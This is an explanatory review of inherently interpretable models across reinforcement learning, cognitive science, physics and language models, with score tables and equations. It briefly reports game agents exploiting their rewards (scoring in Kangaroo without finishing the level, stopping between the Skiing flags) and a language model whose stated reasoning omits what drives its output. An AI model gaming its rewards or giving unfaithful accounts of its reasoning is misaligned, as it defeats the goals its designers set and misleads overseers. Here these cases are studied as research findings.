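Reinforcement learning trains an agent that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy, the function from situations to actions, is usually a neural network, because a decision tree's yes-or-no tests do not change gradually and so do not suit gradient-based training. Engineers can still obtain a tree by training a network first and then fitting a tree to imitate it, a process called distillation.

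A decision tree trained only on recordings of the network's games can make a small mistake and reach a situation the network never got into, where it has no example to follow. The VIPER algorithm (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) lets the tree play and labels every situation it reaches with the action the network would have chosen. It adds these examples to the training data, fits a new tree and repeats the process, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would lead to a much worse result. The finished tree replaces the network, so its tests are the policy itself rather than a post-hoc approximation of it.

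Researchers still use distillation to compare trees with networks. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) distils trained deep agents into trees with 4 to 128 nodes, linear formulas and very small networks. The tasks range from balancing a pole to simulated walking and Atari games. All of these models imitate deep agents, so the comparison depends less on how well each kind learns from rewards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes the distilled trees and tests them on the same benchmark.

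The inputs can limit readability as much as the tree does. The pole-balancing task has 4 input numbers, while the game Breakout, described as a list of objects, has 452. A tree with 128 nodes cannot test even a third of them.

### From objects to relations to actions

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built tree policies for Atari games from a series of readable layers, and called the agents SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). The first layer lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER then distils it into a tree. In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right if the horizontal distance from the player to the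 left flag is more than 15 pixels.

The relations matter because an ordinary tree needs a long series of tests to compare two positions. Without the relations, the trees did worse on 6 of the 9 games. The small networks did noticeably worse on only one, since a network can calculate distances itself.

The table gives average scores over three training runs. In the guided version, the team removed concepts it considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

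| Game | Deep network | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
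| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots can compete with deep agents, and the scores support this for the agents they trained. The scores do not show that a policy can be made readable without losing performance, because the deep networks had to learn from pixels while the SCoBots received nearly perfect object lists from the game's memory. The concept layer in these experiments was therefore not a learned embedding. In a test with simulated detection errors, the networks that choose actions from the relations still learned well on every game except Kangaroo, but the team did not report the same test for the trees.

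The deep agents were also weak on some games. On an older version of the software, the same training method scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix. The scores are not directly comparable because the newer version sometimes repeats the previous action at random. Still, they suggest that a stronger deep agent might have changed the result.

Guidance sometimes changed the goal the agents pursued. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots scored points without finishing the level. The guided SCoBots, which received an extra reward for moving towards the child, finished it. Such rewards can also lead to unwanted behaviour. In Skiing, a reward for being close to the flags produced an agent that stopped between them, so the team had to add a reward for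 speed.

### The Pong agent that ignored the ball

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The unguided SCoBot played well. Surprisingly, its tree showed that in the situation Delfosse and colleagues examined, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

The strategy works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. The team measured a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

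To check this reading of the tree, the team made the opponent invisible but left it in play. This should hardly affect a player who watches the ball, but the scores of both the SCoBot and the deep network fell to the level of random play. The deep network had apparently learned the same shortcut, even though its strategy had looked sensible on its importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision and had marked the ball and both paddles.

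The tree came from a different network, so it did not by itself prove that the deep agent had this fault. But after reading the tree, the team knew which experiment to run, and that experiment showed the fault in both agents. The team then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained it, and the new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. A deep network that works from pixels has no such list to edit, so correcting it would mean changing the images or the training.

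## What do low-dimensional models reveal in science?

Scientists usually fit a model to a rat's choices to learn about the rat. A readable model gives them a hypothesis they can compare with existing theories and test in new experiments. Several groups have looked for such hypotheses by training neural networks that must pass all information through a few numbers, then working out what those numbers do.

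### Networks with one to four units

Psychologists often study learning with simple games of chance. In reversal learning, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is rewarded with a probability such as 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and at some point the probabilities swap without warning. Researchers usually describe the animal's choices with a hand-written model. A model-free reinforcement-learning model, for example, keeps a value for each action and moves the chosen action's value part of the way towards the latest reward. Hand-written models like this have about 2 to 10 parameters, and they can't capture any part of the animal's strategy that the researchers didn't think to include.

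Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used a network in place of the hand-written rule. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its state, from one trial to the next. In these networks the state often had only one to four numbers, one per unit. After each trial, the network updates its state h by

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, n_t + g_t\, h_{t-1},$$

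where n is a proposed new value and the gate g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to keep. The network computes both from the latest action, its outcome and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each possible next action. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, so its update rule is flexible even though its memory is tiny.

The team fitted a separate network to each animal by maximising the probability of the animal's choices. Extra parameters can fit noise, so the team split each animal's trials into ten blocks, tested on each block in turn, and used the other nine for training and choosing settings. They compared the networks with more than 30 classical models on five datasets from monkeys, rats and mice performing three tasks.

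The tiny networks predicted choices better than every classical model on all five datasets. Two units were enough for the monkeys' reversal learning and the rats' task, and four for the hardest mouse task. Larger networks did not do significantly better. Ji-An and colleagues describe the improvements over classical models as statistically significant but sometimes numerically modest.

Networks need more data than classical models. They outperformed classical models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, and did worse with too little data. The three human datasets had 918 to 1,961 participants but only 150 to 200 trials each, so the team trained one large network on all participants' data, then trained a small network for each person to reproduce the large one's predictions. For one mouse, this method reduced the number of trials needed to beat the best classical model from 3,000 to 350.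 The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, although networks with two to four units beat classical models with the same number of state variables.

### Reading a strategy from a plot

A one-unit network has a single preference at any time, which can be written as the log-odds

$$L = \log \frac{P(\text{action 1})}{P(\text{action 2})}.$$

L is the network's preference between two actions, and zero means no preference. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L after a trial against L before it, with a separate curve for each combination of action and outcome. Reversal learning has four combinations, so four curves describe the whole network. A person can predict the network's next choice without looking at any weights by finding the current preference on the curve for the latest action and outcome, then adding the change.

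Different strategies produce different curves. In a simple model-free strategy, a reward for action 1 changes the preference L by α(M − L), where α is the learning rate and M is the strongest possible preference. If α is 0.3 and M is 3, the reward adds 1.5 when L is −2 but only 0.3 when L is 2. Plotted against L, the change is a straight line that crosses zero at L = 3, where the preference settles if the rewards continue. Without a reward, the change is −αL, so the preference drifts back to zero.

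A Bayesian model instead tracks the probability that action 1 is currently better. Going unrewarded after action 1 has the same effect as being rewarded after action 2, so their curves coincide. Surprising outcomes also have little effect on a firm belief. With payoff probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, one reward for action 1 raises the probability that it is better to 70% if it was 50% before, but only to 11% if it was 5%.

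The curves for one monkey looked mostly model-free. Its preference drifted towards zero after failures and changed a lot after unexpected rewards. But the curves were bent, which means the learning rate depended on the current preference, and they were not symmetrical between the two actions. None of the classical models the team tested had these features.

With two units, the plot becomes a map with an arrow at each point, showing where the state moves next. For a monkey, this map revealed an odd rule. After a failure, the value of the chosen action, Q_a, moved towards the value of the other action, Q_b, instead of towards zero:

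$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \alpha_0 (Q_b - Q_a).$$

Suppose α₀ is 0.5 and the monkey tries the action it values at 0.2 instead of the one it values at 0.8. If the attempt fails, the value of the action it tried rises to 0.5. The monkey becomes less sure which action is better, whereas the usual rule would have strengthened its preference. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, which then had four parameters and predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network. In this case, the network helped them find a formula that could replace it with little loss of accuracy.

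Another discovery came from tasks in which each action usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the place determines the chance of a reward. When a reward followed an unusual transition, several rats and mice moved towards having no preference between the actions, which no classical model predicted. The effect was stronger in animals that did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62.

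The method can also correct a mistaken interpretation of an artificial agent. The curves of a network trained to maximise rewards in such a task looked much more like those of a Bayesian model. Earlier researchers had concluded from summary statistics that the network was instead planning with a learned model of the task.

These plots are complete only for very small networks. For networks with three or more units, the team approximated each update with a linear formula and read its coefficients. They used this method to analyse human behaviour with networks of three or four units, although networks of 5 to 20 units predicted that behaviour best. Their account of human strategies is therefore less complete than their account of the monkeys' strategies.

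### Penalising memory instead of limiting units

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), gave every network five state variables. Before a variable z passes to the next trial, the network multiplies it by a learned number m and adds noise with a learned spread σ. The training loss includes β times a penalty on the information each variable passes on, the same kind of penalty as in the β-VAE. A variable that passes on only noise therefore adds nothing to the loss and is in effect switched off.

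Each variable also has its own small update network, and every input to that network passes through another noisy channel. A reader can see which variables are in use and which inputs affect each one. But the update networks are general functions with three hidden layers, so the reader has to plot them to learn what they compute.

The team first tested whether the method could recover known strategies from simulated choices. One artificial agent kept a separate value for each action. The trained network used two of its five variables, and each changed only after the corresponding action. Another agent tracked its average reward across all actions and used that average to adjust a preference. The network again used two variables. One depended only on rewards, and the other depended on the choice, the reward and the first variable.

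They then fitted the networks to 20 rats. The best existing model of these rats, which researchers had built through intensive effort, combined a fast reward-seeking component, a slower one that repeats past choices, and a very slow one resembling the gambler's fallacy. With β at 0.003, the new networks predicted choices about as well as this model. With β at 0.001, they did slightly better than it and about as well as an LSTM, a standard recurrent network without these penalties.

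For one rat, Miller and colleagues show how the model grows as the penalty β falls. At β = 0.03, the network used a single variable that mixed reward-seeking with repetition. At 0.01, it added a slower variable just for repetition. At 0.003, it added a third, very slow variable that changed how the other two were updated. In the human-made model, the slow part affects only the choice, so the network suggests a different mechanism that experimenters could look for. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a hypothesis, because different mechanisms in the brain could produce the same choices.

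Later work has connected these variables to brain activity. Jain (2025) trained a disentangled network to predict both the choices of mice and recordings of their dopamine from the same state variables. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) applied the method to 41 people who did a more complicated task in a brain scanner. The network trained first on choices simulated by a hand-written model and then on the participants' data. It learned a small set of variables that matched the structure of the task, though the hand-written model may have influenced which ones it learned.

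### Skipping the network

A person still has to turn plots of a network into a theory, but some researchers now search directly for a written theory. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose short computer programs, kept those that predicted choices well and asked for improved versions. The resulting programs beat the best existing cognitive models on datasets from three species. However, in a summary of the same project, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) report that a simple unconstrained network predicted choices in those datasets significantly better than both the programs and the cognitive models.

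*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) introduces DataDIVER, which searches for programs that are both simple and accurate. Some of the programs' new predictions held up when the researchers reanalysed existing data. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* takes an intermediate route, fitting recurrent networks to behaviour to obtain short equations.

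### Testing a small circuit inside a larger network

A small model can fit well and still have the wrong mechanism. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, addressed this by intervening. They trained a network of 50 units to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They then looked for a circuit of eight nodes whose activity x reproduces the activity y of all 50 units through a fixed matrix Q:

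$$y = Qx.$$

The circuit's eight nodes stand for the two cues, two colours, two directions of motion and two choices. The circuit explained 96% of the variation in the network's activity on test data. The colour cue inhibits the motion nodes and the motion cue inhibits the colour nodes, so irrelevant information does not reach the choice.

If the circuit is correct, changing one of its connections corresponds to a specific pattern of changes in the 50-unit network. Langdon and Engel made these changes, and the network's behaviour changed as predicted. They also found a similar suppression of irrelevant information in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the same task. Earlier analyses of these recordings had found little suppression because they were based on correlations with the stimuli, not on a model of how the variables affect each other.

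### Force laws from constrained messages

Physicists want a formula that works for cases nobody has measured, rather than just a plot. Symbolic regression can search for one, but the number of candidate formulas grows very quickly with the number of inputs. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to divide the problem into smaller ones. If each of two unknown functions has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together involves 10¹⁸ pairs, while searching for each separately involves two billion formulas.

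They simulated particles that attract or repel one another and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. For every pair of particles, a network φ_e computes a message, which is a list of numbers. The model adds up the messages that particle i receives, and another network, φ_v, turns the sum into an acceleration:

$$a_i = \varphi_v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j} \varphi_e(v_i, v_j)\Big),$$

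where v contains a particle's position, mass and other properties. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages.

Limiting how many numbers each message contains can make the messages represent forces, which they otherwise need not do. If we ignore mass and assume the model is perfect for any number of particles, φ_v must turn the message e₁ from one neighbour into the force f₁, and the sum e₁ + e₂ from two neighbours into f₁ + f₂. So φ_v(e₁ + e₂) = φ_v(e₁) + φ_v(e₂), and φ_v must be linear. If the message has as many numbers as the force has dimensions, φ_v can be inverted, and the message is the force in rotated or stretched coordinates. A longer message can contain numbers that don't affect φ_v's output or that cancel out in it.

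Cranmer and colleagues compared four kinds of message. The standard message had 100 numbers, and the bottleneck message had two or three, matching the number of dimensions in the space. The other two also had 100 numbers, with either an L1 penalty on their absolute size or a KL penalty, as in a VAE. The table shows prediction errors in three dimensions and how well a linear combination of the true forces explained the messages (R²). The last column covers eight simulations: springs, electric charges and two kinds of gravity-like force, each in two and three dimensions.

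| Messages | Error, 1/r² force | R², 1/r² force | Error, charges | R², charges | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.0 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0.013 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 3.6 | 0.994 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 penalty | 3.4 | 0.977 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 6 of 8 |
| KL penalty | 9.8 | 0.214 | 4.2 | 0.425 | 4 of 8 |

The bottleneck made the messages readable without increasing the error in either simulation. The L1 network predicted the charged particles best, but its messages were almost unrelated to the forces, so accurate prediction is not evidence that a constrained embedding has the intended meaning.

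To obtain a law, the team fitted formulas to one number in the message and chose the one with the largest proportional drop in error for each added unit of complexity. In a two-dimensional simulation with a 1/r force, the best formula of complexity 14 had an error of 2.48. At complexity 16 the error fell to 0.47, and at 18 only to 0.42, so the rule selected

$$\frac{4.59\, m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x}{r^2},$$

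where m₂ is the other particle's mass and Δx and Δy are the distances to it along each axis. This is the correct law seen from an arbitrary direction. Symbolic regression on the raw data for six particles, without the network, produced only meaningless formulas that fitted badly.

### A formula that outpredicted its network

The team then tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the masses and positions of nearby halos. They used a simulation with 215,854 halos and the L1 penalty. Only one of the 100 numbers in the message varied noticeably, so they needed one formula for the message and one for the final step. Together these gave

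$$\hat\delta = a_1 + \frac{S}{a_2 + a_3 M}, \qquad S = \sum_{k} \frac{m_k + a_4}{a_5 + (a_6\, d_k)^{a_7}},$$

where δ̂ is the predicted excess density, M the halo's own mass, m_k the mass of neighbour k, d_k its distance and each a a fitted constant. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Both networks are gone from the result, so it is fully interpretable in a way that the graph network was not.

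In the new formula, the fitted exponent a₇ is about 20, so a neighbour 10% closer than a certain distance gets 89% of the maximum weight, while one 10% farther away than that distance gets 13%. The sum is therefore close to the total mass within a fixed radius, which the hand-designed formula also uses. Unlike the new formula, the hand-designed one set the radius in advance and did not divide by a term that grows with the halo's own mass.

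To test the formula on new conditions, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of cases and repeated the whole procedure. They found a formula of the same form and fitted its constants to the remaining cases.

| Model | Error on training cases | Error on the densest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

Replacing the network with the formula increased the error by 28% on familiar cases and reduced it by 37% on unfamiliar ones. The network's extra flexibility helped it fit details of the training range that did not hold outside it. This result comes from one split of one simulation, and a formula with the wrong shape could extrapolate much worse than a network. But it does show that choosing the model with the lower error on familiar data can be a mistake when the model will be used on unfamiliar data.

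### Equations for learned coordinates

The graph network started from known masses and positions. Sometimes scientists have only raw measurements, such as a video of a swinging pendulum, and don't know which quantities the law involves. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find the coordinates and the law together.

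An encoder φ compresses each snapshot x into a few coordinates z, and a decoder ψ reconstructs the snapshot from them. The coordinates must also obey an equation of the form

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Theta(z)\,\Xi,$$

where Θ(z) is a list of candidate terms chosen in advance, such as z₁, z₁z₂ and sin z₁, and Ξ contains their coefficients. The loss has four parts: the error in reconstructing x, the error in the predicted rate of change of z, the error in the rate of change of x that it implies, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients. At intervals during training, the algorithm sets small coefficients to zero for good, which leaves a short equation.

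Champion and colleagues tested this on three simulated systems. In one, they mixed the variables of the Lorenz system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour, into 128 measurements. The method found three coordinates and an equation with seven terms. The equation looked different from the original, but a change of variables gave it the same seven terms with similar coefficients. Its predictions stayed within 1% for the length of the training recordings and then drifted away, as expected in a chaotic system. For a chemical spiral wave described by 10,000 numbers per snapshot, two coordinates left 1.6% of the variation unexplained.

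For the pendulum video, the network used one coordinate, z, and the correct equation was that z's acceleration equals −sin z. Five of ten training runs found this equation. The best run left only 0.08% of the variation in the video unexplained, but 2% of the variation in z's acceleration. A scientist who did not know the answer would have to decide which run's equation to believe.

The finished model is partially interpretable. People can read, solve and analyse the equation, but the encoder and decoder are still neural networks, so nobody can follow how pixels become an angle. Champion and colleagues expect the equation to hold in new conditions where the encoder may fail. If it does, they suggest keeping the equation's terms and retraining the network around them, which is easier than discovering both again.

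The method also needs nearly noise-free data, because noise makes rates of change hard to estimate. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) combines the method with Bayesian statistics to address its limitations. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates the noise from the signal. This network may make the equation more reliable, but it also puts another black box between the measurements and the equation.

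## What does each approach cost in language models?

Two or three numbers were enough to describe a rat's strategy or a pendulum's motion. A language model has to handle every subject that people write about, so a readable one needs either a very long list of concepts or a way to keep millions of connections simple. Researchers have tried both. Inserting one readable layer into an ordinary network reduces accuracy only slightly but leaves the rest of the network opaque. Restricting every weight lets people trace how the model does some small tasks from input to output, but it takes at least a hundred times as much computation.

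A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into an embedding and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's embedding separately. The output layer computes a score for each possible next token y, ℓ_y = h · W_y, where h is the final embedding and W_y is a list of weights for that token. A higher score means a higher probability.

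The usual measure of accuracy is perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### A layer of 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, is the largest concept-based language model available. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company built it.

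A concept layer needs labels, and no existing list of concepts was long enough for general text, so Guide Labs made one with an automated system called Atlas. Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. A concept can be a broad theme such as politics, a narrow one such as ranked-choice ballot counting, or a matter of style such as sarcasm. Each has a short name, a one-sentence description and a set of typical words. An annotator model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, one chunk at a time.

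The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer, and expresses the final embedding as a sum. Some parts of the sum belong to the known concepts from Atlas. Others belong to about 101,000 unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. A residual holds whatever is left. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \varphi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

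where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the contribution of the residual.

As a made-up example, suppose a model is scoring "goal" as a possible next token. The concept "football" adds 2.1 to the score, "formal tone" subtracts 0.3, the unknown concepts add 0.9 and the residual adds 0.4, for a total of 3.1. If an engineer deletes "football" from the sum, the score falls by exactly 2.1, whereas a post-hoc method can only estimate such an effect.

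The exact split does not prevent leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The label would be incomplete even though the variable's contribution to the score would be correct.

Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation. It is a diffusion language model, trained to restore hidden tokens, so a user can hide one word of the input and measure how much a score changes. This test is unreliable in most language models because they were not trained on inputs with gaps, but Steerling-8B was trained on such inputs throughout. The model can also retrieve training passages whose embeddings resemble that of its output. Guide Labs describes these passages as similar to the output and does not claim that they caused it.

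Steerling-8B is partially interpretable, like the knee model, because the transformer beneath its concept module remains a black box. The company does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Guide Labs calculates that the same design would take up less than 1% of a model the size of today's largest.

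To find out whether the concept module makes a model less accurate, Guide Labs trained autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each of several computing budgets, which covered a thousandfold range, it trained models of different sizes to find the best one. The results give scaling exponents, which describe how the best model changes as computing power grows. The module shifted these exponents by a small amount that depended on the kind of model but not on its scale. Guide Labs concludes that the accuracy lost to interpretability does not grow as models get larger.

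However, a small shift in an exponent is hard to measure, and its effect grows with scale. If performance depends on computing power raised to some exponent, a difference of 0.01 in that exponent changes performance by 7% after another thousandfold increase in computing power. The fits from small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11 nats, or about 12% in perplexity. An error of that size could hide a modest drop in performance that did not appear in the small models.

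The company also reports that larger models were easier to interpret. They predicted the concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly and relied less on the residual. Better concept prediction is unsurprising, since larger models predict most things better. The lower reliance on the residual is more informative, because a larger transformer could just as well have stored its extra knowledge there.

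Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of general text, then on 150 billion tokens with more code and mathematics. Its average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. An ordinary model trained with as little computing power might also have scored lower than those models, in which case the concept layer lowered the score by less than 10%. The gap also reflects the choice of data and of diffusion training, so the paired scaling experiments are better evidence of the layer's effect.

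Guide Labs designed the model, chose the interpretability measures and ran all of these tests itself.

### How much of a prediction depends on the named concepts?

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), who had no part in building Steerling-8B, tested whether the changes that affect the model's prediction also affect its named concepts. Their score is 0 if the concepts account for everything the prediction is sensitive to and 1 if they account for none of it. With the 500 most active known concepts, the score fell below 0.1. In a similar test on the written reasoning of another language model, Qwen2.5, the score stayed above 0.8, which means that the model's next token depended largely on information its stated reasoning did not contain.

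Five hundred concepts are only 1.5% of the list but still far too many for a person to check. The team therefore switched off all but the 16 most active ones, so the prediction depended on exactly those 16. This made it less accurate, and the team does not recommend using the model this way. The score also doesn't measure whether a concept's label describes it correctly.

Barbiero and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch to measure what the concepts can do alone. All the models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early transformer, and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They had a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts, which the team extracted by following the Atlas method. One model was an ordinary transformer. The other four had a concept layer and a linear output layer, but differed in the residual:

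- The pure bottleneck had none.
- The second model had an unrestricted residual.
- The third imitated Steerling-8B, whose training discourages the residual from encoding the concepts again.
- The fourth had an isolated residual, which could not influence how the readable part learned.

Isolation trains the readable part and the residual with separate losses. Let F(c) be the scores that the readable part computes from the concepts c, and r(z) the scores that the residual adds. The loss L(F(c), y) trains F to predict the next token y without the residual. The loss L(F(c) + r(z), y) updates only r, so the residual learns to correct F's errors. Switching the residual off after training therefore gives the same readable model as training F by itself.

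The pure bottleneck's perplexity was more than ten times that of the ordinary transformer. With 623 concepts, a model may detect that a story is about a sad dog in a park, but this is little help in predicting whether the next word is "the" or "ran". The residuals closed most of the gap. The model with the isolated residual did best of the four, but with its residual switched off, its perplexity was about as high as the pure bottleneck's.

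Barbiero and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that an accurate model can contain a readable part that still works when the rest is removed. It does not support their broader conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", because most of the accuracy came from the residual, which nobody can read. Making the whole step from concepts to tokens readable would mean accepting the tenfold increase in perplexity.

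The residual also made the models harder to control. In the model with the unrestricted residual, changing a concept had about a third as much effect on the next token as in the pure bottleneck. Isolating the residual roughly doubled that effect. The imitation of Steerling-8B had the weakest average effect, but the comparison is uneven because its interventions insert concept embeddings into the transformer's early layers instead of changing the concept layer. In another test, however, suppressing a group of concepts in the same model reduced the probability of the associated tokens almost to zero.

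### Making the attention readable

Some designs make one component readable in every layer, a middle ground between making a single layer readable and restricting every weight. For example, *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the attention modules and kept the feed-forward networks.

In an ordinary attention module, any token can copy information from any earlier one. In the Prototype Transformer, information can move between tokens only through 32 channels per layer. Each channel k has a prototype, which is a learned list of numbers. The more a token's embedding x_j resembles the prototype, the larger its weight w_k(x_j) in that channel. At position i, the channel holds a weighted average of the earlier tokens:

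$$m_k(i) = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_k(x_j)\, V(x_j)}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_k(x_j)},$$

where V is a linear map. The current token then reads mostly from the channels whose prototypes it resembles.

The number β_k, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a token's influence on channel k decays. When β_k is 0.5, the influence halves with every step, and when it is 0.99, the influence takes 69 steps to halve. A reader can therefore tell from β_k whether a channel tracks local details or the topic of a whole passage. Channels with a low β_k tended to respond to punctuation and common function words.

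Because a channel stores only an average, two unrelated themes in the same channel would blur each other. Yordanov and colleagues argue that this pushes each channel towards a single theme without any concept labels. They trained the Prototype Transformer on 250 million tokens of educational web text and compared it with an ordinary LLaMA-style transformer. They also tested Mamba and DeltaNet, two opaque designs that, like the Prototype Transformer, avoid ordinary attention to save computing time on long texts. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the Elo rating reflects how often another language model rated a model's writing as better.

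| Model | Perplexity | GLUE | Elo for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1042 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

The Prototype Transformer's perplexity was 14% higher than the ordinary transformer's. Interpretability may not explain the whole gap, because Mamba and DeltaNet also did worse than the ordinary transformer on perplexity and GLUE. But the channels become a bottleneck on longer texts. In smaller versions of the models that read 2,048 tokens at a time, the Prototype Transformer's perplexity was 83.0, 34% higher than the ordinary transformer's 61.9.

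The channels are only partly readable. Yordanov and colleagues showed a language model the ten passages that most strongly activated each channel and asked it how many unrelated themes they contained. The average was 3.9, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary transformer's attention heads. The best features that a post-hoc method extracted from the ordinary transformer scored 4.3, so the channels were only slightly more readable than those features.

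Disrupting channels that responded to women lowered the probability of the word "women" by 16.6% in the most affected sentence but by only 3.1% on average. Overall perplexity hardly changed. The edits were precise but weak, which suggests the model also stores the concept elsewhere. The feed-forward networks, which remain opaque, are an obvious candidate.

An older design shows that restricting one component can push complexity into another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the softmax linear unit, which makes the neurons in a feed-forward network compete so that a few dominate. With this unit, more neurons each represented a single concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried weak mixtures of many concepts, which a later normalisation step amplified. Barez and colleagues cite this as a reason to restrict the whole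 network.

### Setting almost every weight to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero. In an ordinary network, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept is spread over many neurons. A neuron with only a few connections cannot take part in many patterns at once, so training tends to give each concept its own neuron.

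A team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a full network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four units to be active at once.

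Even a sparse transformer is too large to understand all at once, so the team looked for circuits. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other unit frozen at its average value over the training data. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

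The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. The circuit was sufficient for the task and also necessary, since removing it and keeping everything else made performance collapse.

### How one model closes a string

In Python, a piece of text can be enclosed in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One of the sparse models chooses the matching mark using 12 units and 9 connections.

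The calculation uses an attention head. For each token, the head computes a key and a value. Later tokens have a query, and copy most from the earlier tokens whose keys match it. The model then proceeds as follows:

1. The first feed-forward network computes two numbers for every token. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both kinds. The other records the type, and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
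2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token's query is a positive constant, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
3. If the copied number is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, it predicts a single one.

A person can check this circuit by hand, and no part of it depends on an unreadable encoder. Its inputs are tokens, which already have a meaning, and every step up to the output is visible. Its two neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of these units also have other roles in text unlike the test examples.

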